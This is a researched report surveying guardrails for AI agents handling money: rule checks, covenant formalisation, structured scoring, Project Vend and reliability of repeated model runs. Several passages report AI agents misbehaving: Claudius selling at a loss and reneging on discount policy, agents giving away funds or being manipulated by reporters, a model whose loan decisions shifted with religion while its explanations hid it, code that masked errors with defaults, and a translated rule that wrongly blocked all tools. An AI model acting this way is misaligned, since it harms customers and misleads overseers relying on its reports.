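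*SafeFinAgent* checks the messages between agents. Its design includes compliance rules, a trained detector for errors such as invented figures, non-existent regulations and out-of-date data, and a mechanism that sends the remaining risk limits with each message. For example, if an account has room for $10,000 of new investments and one agent commits $6,000, the next agent would receive a limit of $4,000.

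In tests on 1,847 scenarios with five models, this design reduced invented or false financial claims by 67% and compliance violations by 72%, while keeping 94% of the performance of an unrestricted system. Simpler guardrails reduced performance by 23% to 41%. The reductions are relative, so if 10% of outputs had broken a compliance rule before, nearly 3% still would, which is a useful improvement for research reports but not enough for payments. Unlike a coded limit, the detector is a trained model that can be wrong. The developers also tested the system on a benchmark they had built themselves.

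### Turning written rules into code

Most financial rules exist only as text in contracts, laws and internal policies, and turning each one into code takes time. A language model can write the code, but any mistakes it makes become part of the guardrail, so the code needs checking.

Loan covenants are conditions that a borrower must keep meeting, such as holding total debt to no more than three times annual earnings. In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) trained small models to translate these clauses into logical formulas, which a solver then applies to the borrower's latest figures. With debt of $290 million and earnings of $100 million, a borrower meets that limit, could borrow $10 million more, and would break the covenant if earnings fell by more than 3.3%.

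A small model answered 65% of such questions correctly when it read the clause and answered directly. Accuracy rose to 95% when Hall and Eiers trained the same model to write the formula and left the calculation to the solver. The formulas also caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of the errors in seven other models' answers, and wrongly flagged about 5% of the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 97% of the questions correctly without any formula, so the strongest models may need the formulas mainly as a check. That score may be inflated, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 was one of the two models that wrote the reference answers.

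Formal proof can find errors that ordinary testing misses. Of 397 formulas that gave the right answer in every test case, the solver proved that 50 (12.6%) would give a different answer from the reference in some other case. Nearly all of these applied a covenant before it took effect, a situation that none of the test cases covered. But the reference was a translation of the contract that two models had agreed on and no lawyer had reviewed, so proving that a formula is equivalent to it doesn't prove that the formula means what the contract means.

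A lender has no reference formula to check against, so Hall and Eiers compared the formulas of two separately trained models. The formulas were equivalent for 92% of the clauses, and 98% of the answers for those clauses were correct. Only 38% of the answers were correct for the other 8% of clauses, so disagreement is a good reason to send a clause to an analyst. Agreement was less conclusive, since 19 of the 132 matching formulas differed from the reference in at least one situation.

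Errors in a translated rule can also stop legitimate work. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a model to turn the customer-service policies of a simulated airline and shop into rules for an agent's tools. Simple automatic checks found that 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules could not work as written. For instance, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the tools for logging in, until the customer had logged in. After the researchers repaired or removed the faulty rules, the resulting set cut the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop.

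The survey *Agentic Trading* warns that using a model to translate rules into code can bring randomness into a layer that should always behave the same way. The remedy is to translate each rule once, have an expert review the result, and reuse the approved code until the policy changes.

Companies already sell such checks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced the general release of one in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The service compares a model's answers with a policy written in formal logic, so it can check whether a chatbot's answer about mortgage eligibility follows the lender's criteria. AWS claims up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct answers, but that is the best result, and a bank would need to measure the accuracy on its own policies. A separate AWS product controls actions and can check whether an agent has permission to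 issue a refund. A firm that wants to prevent losses from agents needs this control over actions most, because an agent can answer a question about refunds correctly and still issue a refund without permission.

### What rules cannot cover

A rule that runs correctly on wrong data still gives a wrong result. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 26 systems for trading options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Of the 22 that could place orders, 10 enforced a limit outside the model. None of the 26 compared its market data with a second source. If the price feed shows a tenth of the true price, a $1,000 cap will let through an order worth $10,000.

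Code can catch some bad inputs. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) rejects any order that relies on out-of-date information. A bank's software can also distinguish "no sanctions flag" from "nobody has checked", and defer the case when the answer is unknown. Similarly, Hall and Eiers' solver returns "undetermined" when a missing figure could change the result. These precautions don't catch data that is recent and complete but false, such as a forged payslip.

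Rules also miss situations that their authors didn't foresee. Nobody giving a trading bot $50,000 would have thought to forbid it from giving away a coin that strangers had named after it. A list of permitted actions handles surprises better than a list of forbidden ones, because it blocks anything new until somebody adds it. If Lobstar Wilde's software had allowed transfers only to a few approved addresses, the tetanus story would have had no effect. But the list also blocks legitimate new payees, so people are tempted to keep widening it.

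Some judgements are hard to write as rules. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) found that formal logic greatly improved results on objective policies but helped little with subjective ones. The logic worked, but the model made mistakes when it extracted subjective facts from the text for the logic to use, such as whether a message was meant to cause harm.

A prototype at Erste Bank, an Austrian bank, could check loan applications against only part of the bank's lending policy. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to extract rules from 90 paragraphs of the policy on corporate loans. Only about 36 gave a rule that the system could check. Many of the others set out definitions, approval procedures or staff responsibilities, and some depended on information outside the loan file.

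The model then checked 11 real applications against those 36 rules. It flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions the bank already knew about and found some that staff had overlooked, but it also raised false alarms. It missed one exception because the file listed covenants from an earlier loan and the model couldn't tell whether they applied to the new one. The model made each judgement itself rather than running coded rules, and many of the checks would be difficult to code. Software can easily confirm that a loan file contains an analysis of the borrower's industry, but a credit officer still has to decide whether it is any good.

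## Fixed procedures and calculation tools

A lender can't write code to judge the quality of an industry analysis, but it can decide in advance how a model or a person should judge it. A fixed procedure sets out which questions to answer, what evidence each answer may use, and how to turn the answers into a decision. Organisations were using such procedures to reduce errors in human judgement decades before language models existed.

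### Delaying the overall verdict

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) propose the mediating assessments protocol for choices such as whether to buy a company. The decision-makers first list a few key attributes, such as the expected cost savings and the quality of the target's managers. They then score each attribute separately, using only the facts that bear on it. They discuss the deal as a whole only when all the scores are on display, unless they find something that rules it out, such as accounting fraud. Kahneman said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald that one of the protocol's main purposes was "to delay intuition".

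People tend to form an overall impression early, from little evidence, and interpret later facts to fit it. Psychologists call this the halo effect. For example, an investor who has just seen an impressive product demonstration may rate the company's managers too highly, although the demonstration revealed little about them.

Most of the evidence for the protocol comes from hiring. In 1956 Kahneman, then in the Israeli Army, found that interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' performance poorly. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the overall ratings had, and combining it with an intuitive judgement made after the scoring predicted best. Dozens of later studies found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones. There is much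 less evidence on business decisions. The article's main example is a venture capital firm whose members believed the protocol had improved several investments, but measuring the effect would take years.

A language model can make a similar error, because if it starts with "approve", it will probably give scores that fit that decision. Asking for the scores first avoids this, but the first score can still influence the second. The strictest version uses a separate call to the model for each score and supplies only the documents needed for that score.

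### Tests on language models

Models show a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined 12 models that scored essays on several criteria. Adjusted for real differences between the essays, the correlation between a model's scores on different criteria averaged 0.26, about the same as in the more halo-prone of two groups of human markers. In another comparison, on two sets of essays, no model had a stronger halo than the more halo-prone human marker. Models therefore seem to need this protection about as much as people do.

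It is less clear that judging each criterion in a separate call helps. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three fast, inexpensive models score essays, chatbot replies and other texts against lists of criteria, either one criterion per call or the whole list at once. Both methods led to the same main conclusions, including that the models repeated one another's errors. But even the single call asked for a verdict on each criterion, so the experiment doesn't compare separate scores with one overall score.

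Splitting a judgement into parts can also hide what is missing. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites Zhang's finding that, on tasks where completeness matters, a judge that had a detailed list of criteria and saw the whole did better than judges that each handled one small part. In a loan file, nobody may notice a missing tax return if no single score depends on it, so the procedure needs a separate check that the file is complete.

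How the scores are combined also matters. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash score travel plans for groups of different sizes. They reworded each plan in 55 ways that should not have affected its score. The table shows the variance of the scores across these versions, so lower numbers mean steadier scores.

| Scoring method | 2 travellers | 3 travellers | 5 travellers | 8 travellers |
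|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| General quality criteria, fixed weights | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Yes-or-no checklist | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 2.22 |
| Score for each traveller, model chooses weights | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Score for each traveller, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

For groups of five or eight travellers, separate scores with equal weights had about half the variance of one overall score. For pairs, the overall score had the lowest variance. The last two methods use the same scores for each traveller and differ only in the weights. Letting the model choose the weights raised the variance by a third for groups of eight and hardly at all for pairs. Splitting a loan decision with three factors might therefore reduce the variance only a little, and the stronger reason to split it is to control which evidence affects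 which score.

*Autorubric* (2026) warns that consistent scores can still measure the wrong thing. Separate scores make errors easier to locate, however. In one of its tests, a judge recognised 70% of brevity cases but only 14% of verbosity cases, a difference that an overall score would have hidden. A bank that stores separate scores could similarly find that its model misjudges collateral but not cash flow.

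Kahneman and his co-authors advise against fixed weights because executives dislike them and because such weights don't account for how factors interact. That advice is reasonable for a board considering one acquisition, but a lender that makes thousands of small loans has more to gain from fixed weights, especially if the alternative is a model whose weights change with the wording of the loan file.

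### A small-business loan in three scores

Suppose a furniture maker asks to borrow $200,000. With the new loan, it would owe $480,000 in total and pay its lenders $80,000 a year. Last year it earned $96,000 before these payments, and it offers machinery worth $180,000 as collateral. In a letter in the file, the owner also says that a hotel chain is about to place a huge order that will double the firm's earnings. There is no signed contract.

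The lender scores each factor from 0 to 10 on a scale it set before seeing the file. The scales and weights here are illustrative.

| Factor | Measure | Scores 0 at | Scores 10 at | This firm | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | Earnings ÷ yearly debt payments | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Leverage | Total debt ÷ earnings | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
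| Collateral | Collateral ÷ new loan | 50% | 150% | 90% | 4 | 20% | 0.8 |
| **Total** | | | | | | | **2.4** |

The lender approves totals of 6 or more, declines totals below 4 and sends the rest to a loan officer, so it declines this application.

If a model read the whole file before scoring anything, the letter could raise all three scores. Four extra points on each would bring the total to 6.4, and the lender would approve the loan. If the letter affected only the cash-flow score, the same four points would bring the total to 4.4, and the application would go to the loan officer. If the software supplies only the accounts and bank statements for the cash-flow score, the letter has no effect. The software therefore removes the letter's influence when it divides up the file, before the model scores anything. The fixed weights only limit the damage if the letter still reaches the model.

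Removing irrelevant text is safer than checking the model's explanation for signs that the text influenced it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven models on loan, hiring and university applications that differed in one detail. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of the explanations cited religion. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other.

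If the hotel order is real, the procedure will have made the lender ignore good news. The lender could add a fourth score for future orders, counting only those with signed contracts. Fixed weights also let strengths make up for a fatal weakness. A firm that can't cover its debt payments could still reach 5.0 with perfect scores for leverage and collateral. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony would treat the ability to cover those payments as make-or-break and assess it first.

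### Leaving the number to a calculator

The model finds the earnings, debts and collateral value in the documents, and ordinary code calculates the ratios and looks up the three loan scores, so none of the scores depends on the model's judgement. The same split works for other products. If a customer asks to "protect my shares until Christmas", a model can turn the request into an option contract with a number of shares, an expiry date and a minimum price, and a pricing engine can calculate what it should cost. For a portfolio, the model can record the client's goals and limits, and an optimiser can find the weights that best meet those goals within the limits.

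Leaving calculations to a tool removes arithmetic errors, and the same inputs always give the same number. In the loan-covenant test described earlier, a small model became far more accurate when it used a solver for the calculation.

The evidence from trading is more mixed. In *Toward Expert Investment Teams*, Miyazaki, Roberts and colleagues (2026) had a team of GPT-4o agents choose large Japanese companies to bet on or against each month. The agents received either raw figures from share prices and company accounts or standard indicators that code had calculated from those figures. The researchers ran each version 50 times and compared Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return by its standard deviation. The calculated indicators gave better results for four of the five portfolio sizes. With 50 shares, for example, the median ratio was 0.90 with the indicators and 0.63 with the raw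 figures.

However, the improvement seems to have come from the price indicators. Without the agent that analysed prices, the version with calculated accounting ratios did worse than the version with raw accounts at the three largest portfolio sizes. Choosing indicators also steers the model towards particular information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of correct arithmetic.

When a calculator does the arithmetic, the remaining errors are in its inputs. Suppose the model takes the furniture maker's earnings from the owner's letter and enters $192,000. Cash flow now scores 10 and leverage scores 7, so the total is 7.9 and the lender approves the loan. The calculation is correct, but one wrong input has changed two of the three scores because both depend on earnings. A model could make a similar error by reading a quarterly figure as an annual one, or by missing a note that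 the accounts are in thousands of dollars. Code can catch some of these mistakes if the model has to return the document and line where it found each figure. The code can then check that the number appears there and that the lender accepts that document for that purpose.

A missing input should stop the calculation. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which bugs left parts of some prompts blank. The system kept running, and the team found the problem only by looking through the saved files. The model that helped write the software made such faults harder to find, because its code often hid errors by substituting default values.

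### Project Vend

The best-known trial of procedures for an agent that handles money is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it in early 2025 under the name Claudius. The first phase went badly, as Anthropic reported that June. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes without doing any research and sold them at a loss. It also announced that it would stop offering discount codes but resumed within days.

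In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), new prompts instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The stock records always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and a new tool let it collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive.

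Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop had heavy losses in April and May 2025 and made a profit every week from October. Anthropic counts the required procedures among its most effective changes. The Decoder credits structure more than the model's intelligence, but the trial can't separate their effects because Anthropic replaced the model twice during the second phase, first with Sonnet 4 and then with Sonnet 4.5. Staff had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, and a laser engraver made the cubes easier to sell at a profit.

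A better model can make a large difference by itself. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a simulated vending business in which each model started with $500. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500.

The improved shop also did much better with honest customers than with hostile ones. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested a kiosk with its own chief-executive agent, it spent its money on items such as a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and was soon ruined, according to Futurism. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since opened a full-size shop that Claude Sonnet 4.6 manages. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts its monthly costs at about $14,300 and its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000. The shop was still losing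 money in September, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Rent alone is $7,500 a month, so these losses are weak evidence about the agent's pricing.

### Supervising and debating agents

Seymour Cash had a mixed record. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Neither agent objected when an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, and a human colleague had to point out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots.

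A supervisor model from another developer may make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with two classifiers, which return probabilities rather than text. When a classifier was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer more than 85% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent. Some of these shared errors may reflect unstated habits of the human raters, but the result is still a reason not to treat agreement between two models as independent confirmation.

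A second agent is more useful if it has something new to check. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts verifiers as a checking procedure if each tests a specific claim and the final judgement uses their results. It excludes several personas scoring the same material, because only their role descriptions differ. By this standard, an agent that compares a quoted price with the supplier's invoice performs a check, but an agent told to be a strict boss may not.

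The most carefully controlled comparison of single agents and teams, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), gave both the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On a test of financial research, single agents scored 35% on average and teams with a central coordinator scored 63%. Teams whose members never communicated still scored about 55%, so roughly 20 of the 28 points gained came without any agent checking another. On the five other tests, the coordinator made almost no difference or lowered the score. It halved the score in a planning game where each step depended on the one before. Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent scored above 45%, a level that newer models will reach on more tasks.

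That test involved research rather than trading. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini build share portfolios for 35 past market scenarios, each lasting one quarter. A single agent's portfolios earned 4.3% on average and fell by an average of 9.8% from their highest point. Averaging the portfolios of three agents with different roles gave a return of 4.2% and a fall of 9.6%, differences that could easily be due to chance. More detailed prompts for the three agents reduced the average fall to 8.3% but also doubled the share held in cash to 17%. If losses shrink in proportion to the money invested, the extra cash explains about 70% of that reduction.

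Letting the agents criticise one another and revise their portfolios reduced the falls further, again partly because the agents held more cash, but returns tended to be lower. The agents also converged. In one long debate, their cash holdings started between 10% and 50% and were all between 55% and 61% by the fifth round. A strict instruction to change no more than 10% of a portfolio during revision improved the Sharpe ratio by 0.14 in debates between two agents, but the gain nearly vanished with a third agent. Across all the experiments, debating agents beat an equal split among the available shares, which a single line of code can produce, only 33% of the time.

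Miyazaki and colleagues found that a team of agents can have too many members. Removing either the agent that analysed company accounts or the one that followed the wider economy raised the Sharpe ratio for every portfolio size. A firm considering a supervising or debating agent should compare it with a single agent and with a simple formula before paying for the extra model calls.

### Requested and enforced steps

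Claudius checked prices because of an instruction in its prompt, so it could still have skipped the check. But it could not buy anything without going through a person, even if a customer persuaded it to, because Anthropic had given it no access to a payment system.

Software can similarly enforce a price check by blocking the next step until the check is done. The sales tool could require a quote number that only the price-research tool issues, and accept it only for the same product and for a limited time. In the loan example, the software could lock the three scores before showing the model the owner's letter. Lobstar Wilde's purchase tool could have recorded the balance before and after each trade and reported the difference, so that the bot didn't have to check the balance itself.

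The software must also check the agent's action against the result of the step, since an agent can look up a price and then ignore it. A sales tool with access to the purchase cost can reject any lower price. Some actions should remain possible when a required step fails. If a research service goes down, a shop can delay a sale, but a trading agent may need to close a losing position immediately. The software should therefore require the research step for orders that add risk and waive it for orders that only reduce risk.

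## Repeated runs, calibrated confidence and abstention

Even when software enforces every step, the model makes a judgement within each one, and that judgement can differ from run to run. A firm might run a model on the same case several times to check that the answer stays the same, to combine the answers into a better one, or to identify cases where no answer is good enough to act on. These aims need different methods, and a system can do very well at one and badly at the others.

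### The same answer every time

Rounding differences can still change a model's answer at a temperature of zero, the setting that removes randomness from the choice of each piece of text. For example, if a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because it rounds 100.4 to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

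The order of the additions can depend on the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together, which varies with demand. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this as the main reason answers vary at zero temperature. The company gave a model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 pieces of text, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

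When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers were identical. But the fix slowed processing, and a smaller model took 42 seconds to handle a set of requests that had taken 26. The number and type of chips can also change the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The problem is worse in reasoning models, because a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

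*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), a study from IBM, measured how often five models gave the same output when rerun on three financial tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, turning questions into database queries and writing summaries for clients. The study had 480 runs, 16 for each combination of model, task and temperature. The table shows the share of identical outputs at zero temperature.

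| Model | Parameters | Questions on filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | not stated | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use small models for regulated work. The difference between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be chance, but 16 runs give only a rough estimate of each rate. The 12.5% is two runs out of 16, and the true rate could be from 3.5% to 36%. Even with a perfect score, the true rate could be as low as about 81%. They also tested only one or two models of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from other differences, such as the software that ran each model. Thinking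 Machines got 1,000 identical answers from a model almost twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B, which suggests that size is not the real obstacle to consistency.

The test also counted any change of wording as a different output, even if the decision was the same. A follow-up study, *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), compared decisions instead, though it is by one of the original researchers and not an independent group. It had models triage 50 invented compliance alerts. Qwen2.5-7B made the same decision in all eight runs on every alert, and Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 82% of them. These figures are not directly comparable, because more runs give a model more chances to change its decision. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a 73% chance of giving the same answer in all of three runs, but only a 43% chance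 in all of eight.

Newer models repeat their decisions more reliably than the steps behind them. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases. On average, 94% to 95% of runs gave the most common decision for the case, but only 45% to 52% used the most common sequence of tools with the same inputs. In one case, all three runs referred a data error to a person, but one had searched for earlier fixes under a slightly different term and found nothing, while the other two had found a record of 50 similar cases. An auditor who saw only the decisions would miss this difference.

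A system can make the same decision every time and still be wrong, so a bank that chooses the more consistent of two systems may choose the less accurate one. Khatchadourian also tested two systems that decide whether a banking agent may carry out an action. Each system judged 108 invented situations three times, and explicit rules determined the correct verdict. Jev, which picks from fixed categories, gave its most common verdict 98.7% of the time but was correct only 54.5% of the time. In 46 situations it gave the same wrong verdict in all three runs. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, a language model, gave its most common verdict 93.1% of the time and was correct 82.6% of the time.

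Consistency is still useful for audits and for treating identical applicants alike. But a bank that only needs a record of a model's decision can save the output with the input and model version, which is easier than trying to reproduce the answer later.

### A better answer by pooling

Averaging removes noise but not bias, and it removes less noise when the judgements share errors. If n judgements each have a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

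σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

The formula comes from adding up the n variances and the n × (n − 1) covariances between pairs of estimates, then dividing by n². As n grows, the formula's second term shrinks towards zero, but its first term stays the same. Suppose a model's estimates of loan losses have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With five estimates and a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average is 100 × (0.6 + 0.4 / 5), or 68, so the standard deviation is about 8.2 points. If the errors were independent, it would be about 4.5 points.

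| Correlation between errors | One judgement | Average of 5 | Average of 20 | Limit with unlimited judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Five judgements remove 80% of the variance that any number of judgements could remove, whatever the correlation between them. A firm therefore gains little from running the same model 20 times rather than five.

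Repeated runs of one model often agree. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave research agents 700 months of simulated investment returns with eight possible predictors and asked whether the predictors could forecast returns better than the historical average. Liu ran three commercial agents three times each on 40 of the datasets. An agent's three runs all agreed on 70% to 85% of datasets, depending on the agent and whether a real predictor was present.

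Differences between runs on the same dataset accounted for 26% of the variance in verdicts for Claude Opus 5.5, 41% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 46% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The rest came from differences between datasets with the same correct verdict, so rerunning can't remove it. Even unlimited runs would reduce the standard deviation by only 14% for Opus and 27% for Terra.

All the runs also use the same prompt. In a related test, Liu added a sentence about earlier research to the prompt. Terra reported a successful forecast for 34% of datasets when the sentence described forecasting as very unlikely to work, and for 87% when it described a genuine signal. Averaging more runs would measure the sentence's effect more precisely but would not remove it.

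A majority vote can increase the error rate. If a model gets a particular case wrong in 60% of runs, a majority vote among five runs will be wrong about 68% of the time. Picking the most compliant of several drafts, as in the portfolio tests, avoids this problem because it uses a coded rule instead of a vote, but it works only where such a rule exists.

Using models from different companies should help more, but their errors are correlated too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65, close to the 0.6 in the loan example. The researchers measured errors against a human rating, so a mistake in that rating would raise the correlation. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem, and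 when two models both got one wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to share more errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This figure exaggerates how alike the models are. Every question resolves to yes or no, so two models that knew nothing and always answered about 50% would both miss by about 50 percentage points in the same direction each time. Their errors would be almost perfectly correlated without any shared misconception. But averaging their answers wouldn't remove that uncertainty, so the figure is still a reason to expect little from pooling.

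Tests of pooled answers have given mixed results. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the votes alone don't show which one. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

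*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) pooled forecasts from 15 models on 94 yes-or-no questions whose answers became known only after the models' training had ended. The simple average of the forecasts had a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A formula with weights learned from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. It gave nine of the models negative weights, so it lowered its forecast when they raised theirs. The models had no web access and were limited to brief reasoning, so a careful forecasting system would probably do better, but a firm shouldn't assume that averaging several models is safe.

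The choice of models matters more than their number. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the results of web research and searched for the most accurate team of five forecasts on 113 questions. The best team drew on four models. Removing Grok 4 reduced the team's accuracy the most, even though Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, because its forecasts differed from the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. The researchers chose the best of 101 possible teams and scored it on the same questions, so its result may be partly luck. They also had only three forecasts from each model, so they could not test a team of five from one model.

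### Knowing when no answer is good enough

A system that can abstain needs a signal that separates its good answers from its bad ones, and agreement between runs can be a weak one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which 53 people ran models 50 times per question on hard science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Abstaining on the other 23% of questions would have lowered its error rate only from 52% overall to 48% on the questions it still answered.

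Agreement was a better sign of a correct answer for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Its error rate was 42% overall and 28% on the questions where its runs mostly agreed. These are old models, but Ding found similar overconfidence in three newer Claude models. It makes sense to stop when runs disagree, but their agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is safe to act on.

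The model's stated confidence is another possible signal. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. Liu's agents were overconfident when they concluded that their forecast would beat the historical average. Opus gave an average probability of 59%, Terra 66% and Sol 69%, but their forecasts beat the average 41%, 35% and 48% of the time, respectively.

A firm with enough past results could correct these numbers by treating Sol's 69% as 48%. But calibration alone doesn't make probabilities useful. If 90% of borrowers repay, a model that gives every borrower a 90% chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated, but a lender can't use it to identify the riskier loans. In Liu's test, the stated probabilities added almost no information beyond the agents' yes-or-no verdicts, so correcting them would have improved calibration without improving the choice of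 when to abstain.

Asking for stronger evidence makes a model abstain more, but it also makes the model miss more real predictors. Liu added a sentence telling the agents to report success only if it would pass a 5% significance test. On datasets with no predictor, the share of runs reporting a successful forecast fell from 34% to 3% for Opus, from 20% to 0% for Sol and from 41% to 1% for Terra. With the strongest signal, the detection rate fell from 74% to 45% for Opus, from 59% to 6% for Sol and from 71% to 15% for Terra.

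Nobody could have predicted these differences from the sentence alone. Liu also tried replacing the agents' own decisions with a fixed statistical test of their forecasts on data they hadn't seen. The test gave false alarms at most 5% of the time and detected 25% to 28% of the strongest predictors across the three agents. It was less sensitive than Opus with the instruction, but its results varied much less between agents.

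Some systems hardly ever abstain when they should. In 36 of Khatchadourian's 108 banking situations, the evidence needed for a decision was missing, so the correct verdict was to send the action for review. DeepSeek sent it for review in 56 of 107 answers. Jev did so in 2 of 108 answers and approved the action in 36, although it never approved an action that the rules clearly forbade.

Abstaining too often also leaves work unfinished. In a simulated bank, an agent with only basic checks completed 121 of 270 scheduled attempts. It completed 81 when DeepSeek also had to approve certain actions, and 70 when Jev had to approve them instead. Many of the refusals occurred because the software automatically refused any request that was too long for the reviewing system, not because of doubt. No person could take over a refused action, so an attempt ended after three refusals.

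### Choosing a threshold for loans

A lender can decide how often a model should abstain by testing it on past loans. In a hypothetical example, a model predicts whether each of 1,000 borrowers repaid, with a confidence level for each prediction.

| Decide only if confidence is at least | Loans decided | Wrong predictions | Error rate | Loans passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1,000 | 112 | 11.2% | 0 |
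| 70% | 900 | 72 | 8.0% | 100 |
| 85% | 700 | 32 | 4.6% | 300 |
| 95% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 600 |

Coverage is the share of cases that a system decides. Raising the threshold from 70% to 95% cuts the error rate by three quarters, to 2%, but also cuts coverage from 90% to 40%. The best choice depends partly on what it costs to send a case to a person. The 2% is an estimate based on eight errors in 400 loans, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. A lender that tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best should also expect a worse result on new loans.

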